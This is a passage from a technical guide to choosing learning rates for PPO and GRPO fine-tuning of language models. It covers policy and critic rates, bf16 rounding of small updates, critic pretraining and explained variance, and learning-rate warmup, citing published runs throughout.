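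PPO also tends to take many steps. In Hugging Face's 2024 summarization study, PPO trained on 1,000,000 answers in batches of 512, with four passes over each batch, for a total of about 7,800 optimizer steps. The SFT stage made one pass through 116,722 examples in batches of 128, or about 910 steps. Both stages had a peak learning rate of 3e-6. A weight that moved by the full rate in the same direction at every step would travel 0.0027 in SFT and 0.023 in PPO, or roughly half that with learning-rate decay. Since many weights in a language model are around 0.01 in size, the movement in PPO would be large enough to replace their values entirely.

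In practice, weights move much less, because the gradient keeps changing direction. If the direction were random at every step, the distance would grow with the square root of the number of steps, and 7,800 steps at a learning rate of 3e-6 would move a weight by about 0.0003.

This difference between steady and random movement is the main reason why noisy advantages call for a low rate. Let the steady part of the gradient move a weight by a fraction $s$ of the rate per step. Covering a useful distance $D$ then takes $N = D/(\alpha s)$ steps, and in that time noise scatters the weight by about

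$$\alpha\sqrt{N} = \sqrt{\frac{\alpha D}{s}}$$

Cutting the learning rate by a factor of ten therefore reduces the scatter by a factor of about 3.2 but requires ten times as many steps. This calculation assumes that the noise in each step is independent, which isn't true of repeated passes over one rollout because they reuse the same answers and advantages.

The number of steps doesn't fully explain why PPO uses a lower learning rate than SFT. Glass and colleagues ran SFT for 1,024 steps at 1e-5, but ran PPO for only about 420 updates at 1e-6. The noise and the fact that PPO's training data come from the policy itself are the remaining explanations. Too high a rate can do damage that lowering it later won't repair, while too low a rate only wastes time.

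### Published rates

In its 2020 summarization work, which Hugging Face later reproduced, OpenAI ran separate learning-rate sweeps for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the reward model and PPO. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) report the same kind of search for InstructGPT, OpenAI's set of GPT-3 models fine-tuned to follow instructions.

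Many recent runs use GRPO instead of PPO. GRPO has no critic but keeps PPO's probability ratio and clipping, so its policy learning rates are also informative for PPO. Gao and Gao (2026), in *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates*, trained Qwen3 models at 1e-6. *Selective-Advantage Entropy-Adaptive Horizon GRPO* (2026) used 5e-6, and *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) settled on 1e-5 after comparing three values.

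| Source | Year | Method and model size | Policy rate | Answers per batch | SFT rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues | 2022 | PPO, 1.3B and 6B | 2.55e-6 to 2.55e-5 (range searched) | – | – |
| Ouyang and colleagues | 2022 | PPO, 175B | 2.55e-6 and 3.74e-6 (both tried) | – | – |
| Hugging Face | 2024 | PPO, 1B, 2.8B and 6.9B | 3e-6 | 512 | 3e-6 |
| Glass and colleagues | 2026 | PPO, 3B to 14B | 1e-6 | 256 | 1e-5 |
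| Gao and Gao | 2026 | GRPO-style, 0.6B to 4B | 1e-6 | 192 | – |
| *Selective-Advantage Entropy-Adaptive Horizon GRPO* | 2026 | GRPO | 5e-6 | 16, with gradients accumulated over 2 batches | – |
| *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* | 2026 | GRPO, 1B | 1e-5 (best of three) | 256 | – |

The highest rates in the table were used in short runs. The GRPO run at 5e-6 lasted 150 steps and the one at 1e-5 only 80, so the product of rate and steps is about 0.0008 in both. For Hugging Face's PPO run at 3e-6, the product is 0.023, almost thirty times as large. A published rate therefore means little without the length of the run. Someone who copies 1e-5 from an 80-step run into one of several thousand steps is not really using the same setting.

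### What happens when the rate is too high or too low

Ouyang and colleagues tried PPO learning rates from 2.55e-6 to 2.55e-5 on their models with 1.3 and 6 billion parameters. They did this with and without a pretraining mix, which combines each PPO update with one that trains the model to predict ordinary text. Without the mix, every run above 8.05e-6 diverged, which leaves little room for error because that is only about three times the lowest rate they tried. For the 175-billion-parameter model, they tried just two rates, both near the bottom of the range.

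The models and the reward model behind that result are from 2022, but a 2026 sweep found a similar pattern. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* trained a 1B model with GRPO on the GSM8K mathematics problems for 80 steps at each of three rates:

| Rate | Accuracy during the run | Accuracy at step 80 |
|---|---|---|
| 3e-6 | Still rising at the end | 0.454 |
| 1e-5 | – | 0.526 |
| 3e-5 | 0.478 at step 30, then falling | 0.372 |

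After 30 steps, the run at 3e-5 had already passed the accuracy that the run at 3e-6 would reach at step 80, so a pilot stopped at that point would have given good reason to choose 3e-5. By step 80, however, the 3e-5 run had fallen below the 3e-6 run. Pilot runs for choosing a learning rate therefore need to last long enough for a decline to appear, or at least for as many updates as the planned run.

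The sweep also suggests that entropy that stays high can be a sign of too low a learning rate. At step 80, the policy's entropy (a measure of how evenly it spreads probability over possible next tokens) was still 0.516 at 3e-6, compared with 0.143 at 1e-5. The policy trained at the lower rate had not yet converged on a way of answering. But low entropy doesn't guarantee that the rate is good. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) compared a higher and a lower rate in PPO itself and found that the higher one reduced entropy faster and reached high accuracy sooner, but with larger fluctuations.

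Sometimes no learning rate improves the policy. *A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO in a Small Language and Vision-Language Model* (2026) applied GRPO to a 4B web agent, a model that operates websites, which had completed 27 of 55 test episodes (49.1%) after supervised training. Low rates left its success rate unchanged, a middle rate lowered it by 15 percentage points, and the highest rate reduced it to zero.

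These runs had no KL penalty, and a penalty might have softened the fall at the higher rates. A test of 55 episodes could also have missed a gain of a few points, but the drop to zero is far beyond chance. Raising the rate made this agent worse, so a flat reward curve does not prove that the rate is too low. If a run does not improve at 1e-6, the cause may be the reward signal or the difficulty of the tasks. It is worth checking whether the sampled answers differ in reward at all before trying 1e-5.

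Published learning rates also depend on how a paper selects runs from its sweep. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) varied the learning rate, the batch size and the number of PPO epochs, among other settings, on a 7B and a 1B model. For its main comparison, it used the runs with the highest reward gain among those with smooth learning curves. This excluded the two PPO runs with the highest estimated gains, which were too noisy. Selecting runs this way is sensible for finding a reliable setting, but the published rate may be lower than the one with the highest reward.

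Other searches cover a narrow range. One PPO search on a 7B chat model, with full fine-tuning and batches of 32, tried only 5e-7, 1e-6 and 2e-6. A search like this can find the best of three reasonable values, but not the learning rates at which training breaks down. Part of the agreement around 1e-6 probably comes from people starting their searches there.

### The case for one rate at every stage

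Hugging Face's study is the best evidence that PPO does not need a separate learning rate. It used 3e-6 for SFT, the reward model and PPO, at three model sizes and with four random seeds, and ran no sweeps. Its 2.8B and 6.9B models beat OpenAI's released 1.3B model, and a GPT-3.5 judge preferred summaries from the best 6.9B model to the human-written references almost 80% of the time.

In two of the 1B runs, the KL divergence from the SFT model, summed over each answer, reached about 50 and 85, and the judge preferred the policy's summaries to the references less than 20% of the time. One of the two policies had learned to omit the spaces between words. Yet both runs scored higher than the others on PPO's objective, even after the KL penalty, so the study attributes the failures to over-optimization of the reward model, not to the learning rate.

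The reward model is a likely cause of the decline. In a separate check, the 1B reward model agreed with GPT-3.5 about which of two summaries was better only about 40% of the time, which is worse than chance. The 2.8B and 6.9B reward models agreed with it 73% and 77% of the time. A policy trained to maximize the 1B model's reward should therefore be expected to do worse in GPT-3.5's judgments. A lower learning rate would have slowed the drift and might have left the policy closer to its starting point after 7,800 steps, but the policy would still have moved in the same direction. The usual remedies for that are a better reward model, a stronger KL penalty or an earlier stop.

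The shared rate also challenges common practice less than it might appear to, because 3e-6 is close to the usual PPO rates and below the 1e-5 that Glass and colleagues used for SFT. The study shows only that SFT works at a rate suited to PPO. The divergences that Ouyang and colleagues saw above 8.05e-6 suggest that PPO often would not work at a rate suited to SFT.

### Adjusting the rate to the run

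The bound at the start of this section contains the square root of the number of weights. If gradients had the same length in every model, a model with 100 times as many weights would need a tenth of the rate to keep the same limit on the first step. The rates for the 175B InstructGPT model were lower, as this predicts. Published runs between 1 and 14 billion parameters show little sign of the pattern. Hugging Face used one rate from 1B to 6.9B, and Glass and colleagues used one rate from 3B to 14B, so model size is a weak reason to change the rate within that range.

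Batch size has a less obvious effect, because Adam cancels the overall scale of the gradient. Let a weight's true gradient be $\mu$ and the noise from one answer have standard deviation $\sigma$. With $B$ independent answers, Adam's average step is roughly

$$\alpha\,\frac{\mu}{\sqrt{\mu^2 + \sigma^2/B}} \;\approx\; \alpha\,\frac{\mu\sqrt{B}}{\sigma} \quad\text{when noise dominates}$$

Sampling four times as many answers therefore doubles the average step length at the same learning rate. This probably explains another result from the web agent. In *A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO in a Small Language and Vision-Language Model*, sampling 16 or 32 answers per task did not help, and at a high learning rate it made the agent fail sooner, which the paper attributes to a larger effective step.

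The formula also gives a reason to raise the learning rate with the batch size. If the total number of answers is fixed, a batch four times as large leaves a quarter as many steps. Each step moves the policy twice as far, so the policy covers half the total distance, and doubling the rate makes up the difference. This is the square-root rule often recommended for Adam. In PPO, the rule carries a risk that it doesn't have in supervised training, because the longer steps must all stay close to the policy that generated the data. It is safer to keep the rate unchanged at first and accept slower progress per answer.

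More passes over each rollout have a similar effect. Hugging Face's four passes, with one minibatch each, make four steps per rollout, while two passes over a rollout split into eight minibatches make sixteen. Steps on the same answers tend to point in the same direction, so sixteen steps can move the policy up to four times as far as four steps before it generates new data. Clipping limits only some of this movement, starting with the second step. When the number of steps per rollout increases, lowering the learning rate in proportion is a cautious starting point, and the logged approximate KL will show whether the reduction was needed.

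LoRA needs a higher rate, and the form of its added term, $(a/r)BA$, shows why. Adam's first step moves each entry of $B$ from zero by about $\alpha$, and the effective weight changes by

$$\Delta W_{ij} = \frac{a}{r}\sum_{k=1}^{r} \Delta B_{ik}\,A_{kj}$$

Suppose $r = 16$, $a = 32$, and the entries of $A$ are random with a standard deviation of 0.009, a common starting scale for a layer with 4,096 inputs. The sixteen terms have mixed signs and add up to about $0.036\,\alpha$. Multiplying by $a/r = 2$ gives a typical weight change of about $0.07\,\alpha$, so a change of 1e-6 requires a LoRA rate of about 1.4e-5. The factor of fourteen is a rough guide because it depends on the rank, the scaling constant and the size of the layer, and it changes as $B$ grows.

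One PPO hyperparameter search, aimed at making models' output less toxic, used LoRA adapters of rank 2 to 8 and compared learning rates of 1e-5, 5e-5 and 1e-4. The lowest rate, 1e-5, worked best with both 32 and 1,024 training samples. The learning rate and the number of passes through the training set mattered more than the other settings. A low rate with few passes left the policy undertrained, while a high rate with many passes tended to overfit. Because 1e-5 was the lowest rate tested, the best value might have been lower still. The selected runs also made 20 PPO epochs on each rollout, far more than usual, which would by itself favor a low rate. LoRA rates of 1e-4 and above are common in supervised fine-tuning, but this result is a reason to test them before using them in PPO.

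### Updates too small for bf16

A low rate has a cost besides time. Most systems run the policy in bf16, a number format with 8 significant bits, in which the gap between neighboring values near a weight $w$ is

$$u(w) = 2^{\lfloor \log_2 |w| \rfloor - 7}$$

For a weight of 0.01, the gap between adjacent representable values is $2^{-14}$, or about 6.1e-5. Rounding to the nearest value leaves the weight unchanged unless the update exceeds half that gap, about 3e-5, which is thirty times larger than a step of 1e-6. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) estimates that at a learning rate of 3e-6, a typical step changes only weights smaller than about 0.00077. At 1e-6, the same estimate gives 0.00026.

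The other updates are permanently lost unless the optimizer keeps a 32-bit copy of the weights, often called a master copy. Without one, a weight of 0.01 could receive ten thousand steps of 1e-6 in the same direction and never change. *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates* (2026) studies this failure in models that control robots. Any update smaller than 1/512 of the weight has no effect, and some updates up to 1/256 are also lost. Weight decay also has no effect when the software applies it as a separate multiplication, because the factor is so close to 1. This failure depends only on the number format and the size of the steps, so it applies equally to PPO.

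A 32-bit master copy accumulates small updates, so the weight of 0.01 changes in the bf16 copy after about 31 steps in the same direction. The policy does learn, but the bf16 copy, which generates the answers, lags behind the master copy that the optimizer updates.

Gao and Gao measured this delay. With Qwen3-1.7B at a rate of 1e-6, only 0.4% to 0.5% of the bf16 weights, or seven to eight million, changed at each step. The policy kept changing, but it lagged behind the master copy by 50 to 150 steps. At 3e-7, their formula predicts that only 0.13% of weights would change per step. When a schedule lowers the rate toward zero, the bf16 copy eventually stops changing while the optimizer continues to adjust the master copy.

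PPO's measurements do not show the delay, because both log-probabilities in the ratio come from bf16 weights that have been through the same rounding. In Gao and Gao's runs, the average absolute log-ratio between the training and generation software stayed near 0.01 per token. The log-ratio between the 32-bit master weights and their bf16 copy grew to between 0.10 and 0.16 on mathematics problems and to about 0.45 on a set of logic puzzles. Lower learning rates reduced the gap between the training and generation software but widened the gap between the master and the copy. This complicates the finding in *Beyond Precision* that a well-timed cut in the learning rate suppresses training-inference mismatch, since the same cut can widen the gap that PPO's measurements miss.

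One test isolates the effect of rounding. On 64 logic puzzles, a single optimizer step at 1e-6 raised the accuracy of a 32-bit policy from 0.17 to 0.84, while the bf16 policy stayed at 0.19 for three steps. The test is small, and a gain that large from one step probably reflects a change in the form of the answers more than better reasoning. Still, the result confirms that a step of 1e-6 is not negligible for the model as a whole, even though it is smaller than the rounding error of most weights.

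Their remedy is stochastic rounding, which rounds a weight up with a probability equal to its fractional position between the two neighboring values, so that the rounded weight is correct on average. After one step of 1e-6, the weight of 0.01 has about a 1.6% chance of moving to the next value. The program must then compute the loss with the same rounded copy of the weights that generated the answers. A related method that carries rounding errors forward ended with zero accuracy in all four long runs when the program computed the loss with the 32-bit master weights instead.

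Over 25 pairs of runs with matching seeds, the combined method finished more than one point ahead of ordinary rounding in 18, level in 6 and behind in 1, with an average gain of 6.1 points. On zebra puzzles (logic puzzles about who owns what), ordinary rounding reached an average accuracy of 0.57 and then fell to 0.33. Three of the four runs with the new method ended between 0.62 and 0.70, but the fourth dropped to 0.34 in its last fifteen steps. The models had at most 4 billion parameters and the algorithm was a relative of PPO without a critic, so the size of the gain may not carry over to larger models or to PPO itself. Gao and Gao found one task on which the delay helped by acting as a brake, though an adjustable delay did better still.

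*Closing the BF16-FP16 Convergence Speed Gap in RL Post-Training with Stochastic Rounding* (2026) reached a similar conclusion by comparing bf16 with fp16. Both formats use 16 bits, but fp16 has three more significant bits, so the gaps between its values are eight times smaller for ordinary weights. At the same learning rate, training was slower in bf16 than in fp16. A higher rate brought bf16 up to the speed of fp16 but increased the KL divergence from the reference model. Stochastic rounding matched the speed of fp16 with less divergence than the higher rate. Raising the rate to get past the rounding threshold is a poor solution because the larger steps also apply to the small weights that were already moving.

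Rounding also affects what people conclude from finished models. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) compared released models with their starting points in bf16 and found that reinforcement learning had left 36% to 92% of the weights unchanged, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% for SFT. Some of the difference may come from lower learning rates, since a weight that moved by less than half the gap between adjacent bf16 values counts as unchanged, so it isn't necessarily evidence that reinforcement learning acts on a small, select part of the network.

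When the learning rate is near 1e-6, the first thing to check is that the optimizer keeps 32-bit master weights, because a setting that loads the whole model in bf16 can remove them without an error message. The second is which copy of the weights is evaluated. Gao and Gao found that, with ordinary rounding, the saved 32-bit checkpoint could score 12 to 50 points lower than the bf16 copy that had been generating the answers, so one copy's score is a poor guide to the other's.

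## Setting the critic's learning rate and giving it a head start

A critic with its own optimizer usually has a higher learning rate than the policy, by a factor of 2 to 18 in published runs. *VAPO* (Yue, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) used 1e-6 for the policy and 2e-6 for the critic in a system for mathematical reasoning, because the critic has to update faster to keep up with the policy.

### Why the critic can learn faster

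The critic is trained by ordinary regression. When $\lambda$ is 1, its target at each token is the reward that actually followed, so if one update overshoots, later updates correct the prediction. The critic also generates no text, so a bad update corrupts only the advantages, and the policy's answers still provide the data the critic needs to recover.

Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) suggest in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* that regression also tolerates noise better than the policy's objective does. They trained the critic with $\lambda = 1$, the noisiest setting, and varied $\lambda$ only for the policy. Lowering the policy's $\lambda$ from 1 to 0.99 raised accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 29.4% to 41.9%.

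A critic that learns too slowly lags behind an improving policy, while one that learns too fast follows the luck of the latest batch. Suppose the true expected reward rises by $c$ per rollout. After each rollout, the critic closes a fraction $\kappa$ of the gap between its prediction and the average reward it observes, which has noise of standard deviation $s$. Its typical error on the next rollout settles at

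$$\sqrt{\left(\frac{c}{\kappa}\right)^2 + \frac{\kappa}{2-\kappa}\,s^2}$$

With $c = 0.005$ and $s = 0.1$, the error is about 0.10 at $\kappa = 0.05$, 0.04 at $\kappa = 0.2$ and 0.08 at $\kappa = 0.8$. Raising the learning rate or taking more steps per rollout increases $\kappa$. The best learning rate therefore depends on how quickly the policy is improving and how many answers each batch contains.

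### What a wrong critic does to the advantages

If the policy solves a problem 70% of the time, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, an accurate critic predicts 0.7 at the start. Correct answers then get an advantage of +0.3 and wrong ones get −0.7. A lagging critic that predicts 0.2 gives advantages of +0.8 and −0.2 instead.

If $\lambda$ is 1, this error makes the policy's gradient noisier but does not change its average direction. The critic's prediction $b$ depends only on the text before the token, so its contribution averages to zero over the tokens that the policy might have chosen:

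$$\sum_{y_t} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\,b = b\,\nabla_\theta \sum_{y_t} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) = 0$$

The noise is still harmful because it raises the mean squared advantage, from 0.21 to 0.46 in the example. The cancellation is exact only for the first optimizer step after a rollout, because after that clipping begins to treat positive and negative advantages differently.

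When $\lambda$ is below 1, the advantage also includes the critic's predictions after the token. These predictions depend on which token the policy chose, so their errors do not cancel. The policy can then learn to write tokens that raise the critic's prediction without raising the reward.

### One network or two

If the critic is only a value head on the policy's network, the two share a trunk and one loss:

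$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{policy}} + c_v\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{value}}$$

The value-loss coefficient $c_v$ sets how strongly the value loss affects the trunk, the weights that the policy and critic share. Suppose the policy loss gives a trunk weight a gradient of 0.001 and the value loss gives it −0.02. At $c_v = 0.1$ the sum is −0.001, so the update moves the weight in the direction that reduces the value loss but increases the policy loss. At $c_v = 0.01$ the sum is 0.0008, and the update reduces the policy loss instead. A newly initialized value head makes large errors, so its gradients can outweigh the policy's in the trunk early in the run and change the text the model writes.

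Changing the value-loss coefficient $c_v$ only partly substitutes for changing the critic's learning rate. It hardly affects how fast the value head itself learns, because the head receives no gradient from the policy loss and Adam cancels any constant factor. Speeding up the head requires a separate learning rate for its weights. *CLaaS* (2026), a study of continual learning, added a value head to an 8B model and trained it at the policy's learning rate.

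When the policy and critic are separate networks, the critic's own learning rate sets how fast it learns. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2024) warn in *OpenRLHF*, a paper on a widely used training library, that merging the two networks saves memory but can reduce performance. Merging also prevents the critic from starting as a copy of the reward model.

The separate critic can take up a lot of GPU memory. In *T1*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a 122B model to work in a Linux terminal, using a critic of the same size. To fit both on the same GPUs, they had to move each network out of GPU memory while the other was in use.

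### Published rates

In *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) set the critic's learning rate to 5 times the policy's when they trained pretrained models to reason without SFT. *Turn-PPO* (2025), which trained agents for tasks such as online shopping, reports that the critic needs about 5 to 10 times the policy's rate and that training can otherwise stagnate or diverge.

| Source | Model | Policy rate | Critic rate | Ratio | Critic's starting point |
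|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *OpenRLHF* | 7B | 5e-7 | 9e-6 | 18 | Reward model |
| Yuan and colleagues | 32B | 1e-6 | 2e-6 | 2 | Reward model, then critic-only training |
| *VAPO* | 32B | 1e-6 | 2e-6 | 2 | Reward model, then critic-only training |
| *Open-Reasoner-Zero* | 7B and 32B | 1e-6 | 5e-6 | 5 | Pretrained model with a random value head |
| *Turn-PPO* | Qwen3 | 1e-6 | 1e-5 | 10 | – |
| Glass and colleagues | 3B to 14B | 1e-6 | 1e-5 | 10 | – |
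| Yang and colleagues | 122B | 1e-6 | 1.5e-5 | 15 | Critic from an earlier run |
| *CLaaS* | 8B | Same as critic | Same as policy | 1 | Shared trunk |

The ratio of the learning rates can understate how much faster the critic moves than the policy. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* took one policy step per rollout but split the same data into 12 minibatches for the critic, so its critic could move up to 60 times as far as the policy between rollouts. In *T1*, the ratio of the rates is 15 according to the paper's notation, although its introduction gives 30. The notation sets the critic's rate at 30 times a base rate of 5e-7 and the policy's at twice that base.

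The two runs that set the critic's learning rate to twice the policy's contradict the claim that every critic needs at least five times the policy's rate. Both gave the critic a head start, so it had less left to learn.

Yang and colleagues tested the ratio more directly in runs with a 27B model. They measured explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect critic and negative for one that adds noise. Raising the ratio from 10 to 20 improved explained variance from −39 to 0.11, and a ratio of 30 shortened the critic's warm-up further. Reward stayed flat at every setting, so the critic was not the only problem, and the researchers turned to their training data. For a separate critic without a head start, 10 is a reasonable first ratio to try, but raising it is unlikely to fix a run whose problem lies elsewhere.

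### Starting from the reward model

A reward model is an obvious starting point for the critic because it already reads an answer and outputs a number, but it learned to score only finished answers. Its output partway through an answer is not a forecast of the final score, and Yuan and colleagues found that it tends to be lower at earlier tokens because the text so far is less complete.

As the answer grows, the critic's prediction rises even when the answer is not getting better. Each rise enters the advantage as a positive $\delta_t$. If the prediction climbs by 0.001 per token over a long answer and $\lambda = 0.95$, the climb adds about $0.001/(1-0.95) = 0.02$ to the advantage of an early token. The final reward's weight in the advantage is $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.006, for a token 100 places from the end, and almost zero for a token 1,000 places from the end. Early tokens therefore get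 a positive advantage whether the answer is right or wrong.

In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, this bias was largest at the earliest tokens, and the policy's answers became much shorter as accuracy fell. They attribute the shortening to the policy favoring early tokens. Another likely cause is that the critic's prediction rises most when the text moves toward a conclusion, which rewards the policy for finishing early.

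The danger is greatest for long answers. *OpenRLHF* recommends starting the critic from the reward model in chat training, where answers are shorter and the reward model's score is the reward. Even there, it recommends freezing the policy at first so that the critic can adjust.

### Training the critic before the policy

During a head start, the policy generates answers as usual but is not updated. The critic learns to predict the final rewards of these answers, with $\lambda = 1$ so that its targets do not depend on its own predictions. PPO then begins with this critic. If the policy and critic share a trunk, freezing the policy also freezes the trunk, so only the value head can learn.

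The clearest test comes from *VAPO*, which trained its critic for 50 steps before updating the policy. The full system scored 60 on AIME 2024, while plain PPO scored 5. Removing only the critic's pretraining reduced the full system's score to 11, the largest drop from removing any one of the seven components tested.

Yuan and colleagues varied the length of the head start and compared the policies after 100 steps of PPO:

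| Critic-only steps | AIME accuracy | AIME, at least one correct in 32 attempts | GPQA (science questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20.6% | 56.7% | 43.9% |
| 100 | 30.1% | 63.3% | 48.5% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 63.6% | 48.4% |

Fifty steps were too few on all three measures. The researchers suggest that 150 steps may have overfitted the critic, but only the first column supports this, and the five-point gap could be due to chance. The way the critic's loss fell may explain why stopping early gives worse results. It fell quickly at first and then slowly. The researchers interpret the fast phase as the critic learning the range of the rewards, and the slow phase as it learning which tokens make success more likely.

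In another of their comparisons, plain PPO scored 5.6% and PPO with a pretrained critic scored 29.4%. The gap may not be due to the head start alone, because the second run probably also raised $\lambda$ from 0.95 to 1. Three of its four test scores are identical to those of a run with $\lambda = 1$ for both models.

*EVPO* (2026) tried two remedies on Sokoban and FrozenLake, two small puzzle games. One trained the critic alone for 200 steps. The other trained the policy and critic together from the start, but used the batch's average return as the baseline instead of the critic's predictions for the first 50 steps in Sokoban and the first 25 in FrozenLake. Both did better than ordinary PPO with the same seed. The second remedy gives the critic no extra training before the policy starts to learn, so its success suggests that the harm comes from using the critic's early predictions. It also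 needs no rollouts from a frozen policy.

A head start is not always necessary. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* began with a random value head and apparently no critic-only phase, yet its 32B model reached 48.1% on AIME 2024. Yuan and colleagues' PPO variant, which used the same base model and a pretrained critic, reached 48.8%. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* used $\lambda = 1$ for the policy as well, so the critic's early errors added noise without biasing the average gradient, and 12 critic steps per rollout helped the critic catch up. The case for a head start is therefore strongest when answers are long and the policy's $\lambda$ is below 1.

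### Telling when the critic is ready

Explained variance compares the spread of the critic's errors with the spread of the returns $R$:

$$\text{EV} = 1 - \frac{\operatorname{Var}(R - V)}{\operatorname{Var}(R)}$$

It is 1 if the critic predicts every return exactly and 0 if the critic always predicts the same number. Four answers, two of them correct, are enough to show how it behaves:

| Return | Critic A predicts | Error | Critic B predicts | Error |
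|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 3 | −2 |
| 0 | 0.3 | −0.3 | −2 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | −1 | 2 |
| 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 4 | −4 |

The returns have a variance of 0.25. Critic A's errors have a variance of 0.0725, so its explained variance is $1 - 0.29 = 0.71$. Critic B's errors have a variance of 6.75, so its explained variance is $1 - 27 = -26$. Subtracting Critic B's predictions makes the advantages far noisier than subtracting nothing.

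Values this bad occur in practice. In one run by Yang and colleagues, a critic without a head start began at −33.6 and was below zero in 30 of 58 logged steps. In another run, the critic had already trained for one pass over an earlier set of tasks, alongside a policy that the researchers then discarded. It never fell below zero and leveled off between 0.71 and 0.86. The runs also differed in rewards and tasks, so the head start may not explain the whole difference.

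No single threshold for explained variance suits every task, because some of the variation in returns is luck. If the policy solves half the problems 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, even a perfect critic can reach only 0.64 before the answer begins. The limit is zero if the policy solves every problem half the time. Predictions can improve as the answer unfolds, so the average over all tokens is usually higher. In *Knowing When to Ask* (2026), which trained models to use tools, the critic of a 7B model passed 0.60 only after about 100 steps of PPO, despite a head start, and ended at 0.79. The critic of a 3B model took about 150 steps and ended at 0.76.

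Explained variance also misses a constant error. Adding 2 to all of Critic A's predictions leaves explained variance at 0.71 but makes every advantage too low by 2, so the average error needs a separate check. With $\lambda$ below 1, explained variance can overstate the critic's accuracy, because the computed returns include some of the critic's own predictions. A safer check compares the predictions with the rewards that actually followed, on answers the critic has not trained on.

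*Limite 1B* (2026), a report on a small language model, tracked its critic's explained variance and loss on held-out answers, along with AUC, the probability that the critic ranks a correct answer above an incorrect one. Critic A has an AUC of 1 because it rates both correct answers above both wrong ones. The critic in *Limite 1B* trained for 501 updates, well past the point where the curves leveled off, because a better critic makes the policy's gradient less noisy.

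A practical rule is to start training the policy once explained variance on new answers is positive and has stopped rising, and the average error is close to zero. Yuan and colleagues and *VAPO* advise waiting until the critic's loss and explained variance are "sufficiently low". The explained variance part must be a slip, since a better critic has higher explained variance.

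## Scheduling warmup and decay

Most PPO and GRPO runs start with a short learning-rate warmup. After that, older runs often lowered the rate to zero, while many recent ones keep it constant.

### Why the first steps need a lower rate

On its first step, Adam moves almost every weight by the full learning rate, in a direction that depends on the sign of one noisy gradient. If a weight's true gradient is a tenth as large as the noise in one minibatch, the measured gradient has the correct sign only 54% of the time, so about 46% of such weights would move in the wrong direction.

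Later steps are less random because Adam averages past gradients. If noise dominates and is independent from step to step, the random part of step $k$ has a typical size of about

$$\alpha\,\sqrt{\frac{1-\beta_1}{1+\beta_1}\cdot\frac{1+\beta_1^k}{1-\beta_1^k}}$$

With $\beta_1 = 0.9$, this starts at $\alpha$, falls to $0.45\,\alpha$ at the fifth step and $0.33\,\alpha$ at the tenth, and levels off at $0.23\,\alpha$. The useful part of the step stays near $0.1\,\alpha$ throughout.

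Linear warmup over $W$ steps sets the rate to

$$\alpha_k = \alpha_{\max}\,\min\left(1,\ \frac{k}{W}\right)$$

With $W = 10$, the random part of the first step falls to a tenth of $\alpha_{\max}$. By the time the learning rate peaks, Adam's averaging has removed two thirds of the randomness. Ten or twenty warmup steps are therefore enough for this problem, and a warmup of $W$ steps loses only about $W/2$ steps' worth of movement.

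PPO adds to the risk at the start of training because clipping has no effect on the first optimizer step after a rollout, and an untrained critic makes the early advantages unreliable. Raising the policy's learning rate slowly gives the critic time to improve, provided the critic's own warmup is shorter. OpenAI's 2019 code got some of this protection from TensorFlow's version of Adam, which Hugging Face found makes the early steps smaller.

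### Published warmup lengths and the evidence for them

Ouyang and colleagues raised the learning rate from a tenth of its peak over the first 10 rollouts. They split each batch of 512 answers into eight minibatches and made one pass through it, so their warmup lasted 80 optimizer steps. *Learn Hard Problems During RL with Reference Guided Fine-tuning* (2026), which follows the recipe of a GRPO variant called DAPO, also used 80 warmup steps, spread over 20 rollouts of four steps each. *Open Vision Reasoner* (2025), which used PPO with a separate critic, warmed up for 50 steps.

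Other warmups are much shorter or longer. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (2025) used 10 steps out of 400, and *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) used 5 out of 35. *Reinforcement learning to improve large language model-based automated code compliance systems* (2026) used 200 out of 2,000 GRPO steps, a 10% warmup taken from standard values, and did no tuning.

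There appears to be no controlled test of warmup in PPO on a language model. The closest is in *A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO in a Small Language and Vision-Language Model*, which added linear warmup and cosine decay to some of its runs. This is a poor test of warmup's effect because it added both at once and no learning rate improved its web agent.

The evidence from pretraining is better. *Analyzing & Reducing the Need for Learning Rate Warmup in GPT Training* (2024) trained GPT-2 from scratch for 5,000 steps, varying the warmup while keeping the peak rate and the decay phase the same. Runs without warmup progressed faster at first, but a run with 5% warmup soon overtook the best of them, and they never caught up. In *Why Do We Need Warm-up?* (2025), small language models predicted text best when warmup took up 10% to 20% of training. Warmup also made high peak rates usable. At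 a peak rate of 1e-2, for example, a model with 70 million parameters did much worse without it.

These models started from random weights, and their learning rates were thousands of times higher than those in PPO. PPO starts from a trained model, so it may need less warmup or none. The practice is based on custom, the arithmetic above and this indirect evidence. Percentages from pretraining are a poor guide to the length of warmup, because 10% is 40 steps in a 400-step run and 780 steps in a 7,800-step run.

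A long warmup can also distort comparisons between methods. *Let the Batch Decide, On- or Off-Policy* (2026) evaluated three methods after 15 and 30 rollouts. Two were still warming up, with learning rates of 6.9e-6 and 8.7e-6, below the 1e-5 target, while the third had finished. The paper discloses this difference, which could explain part of any gap in the scores.

### Decay shapes

Leaving warmup aside, the common schedules for a run of $N$ steps are

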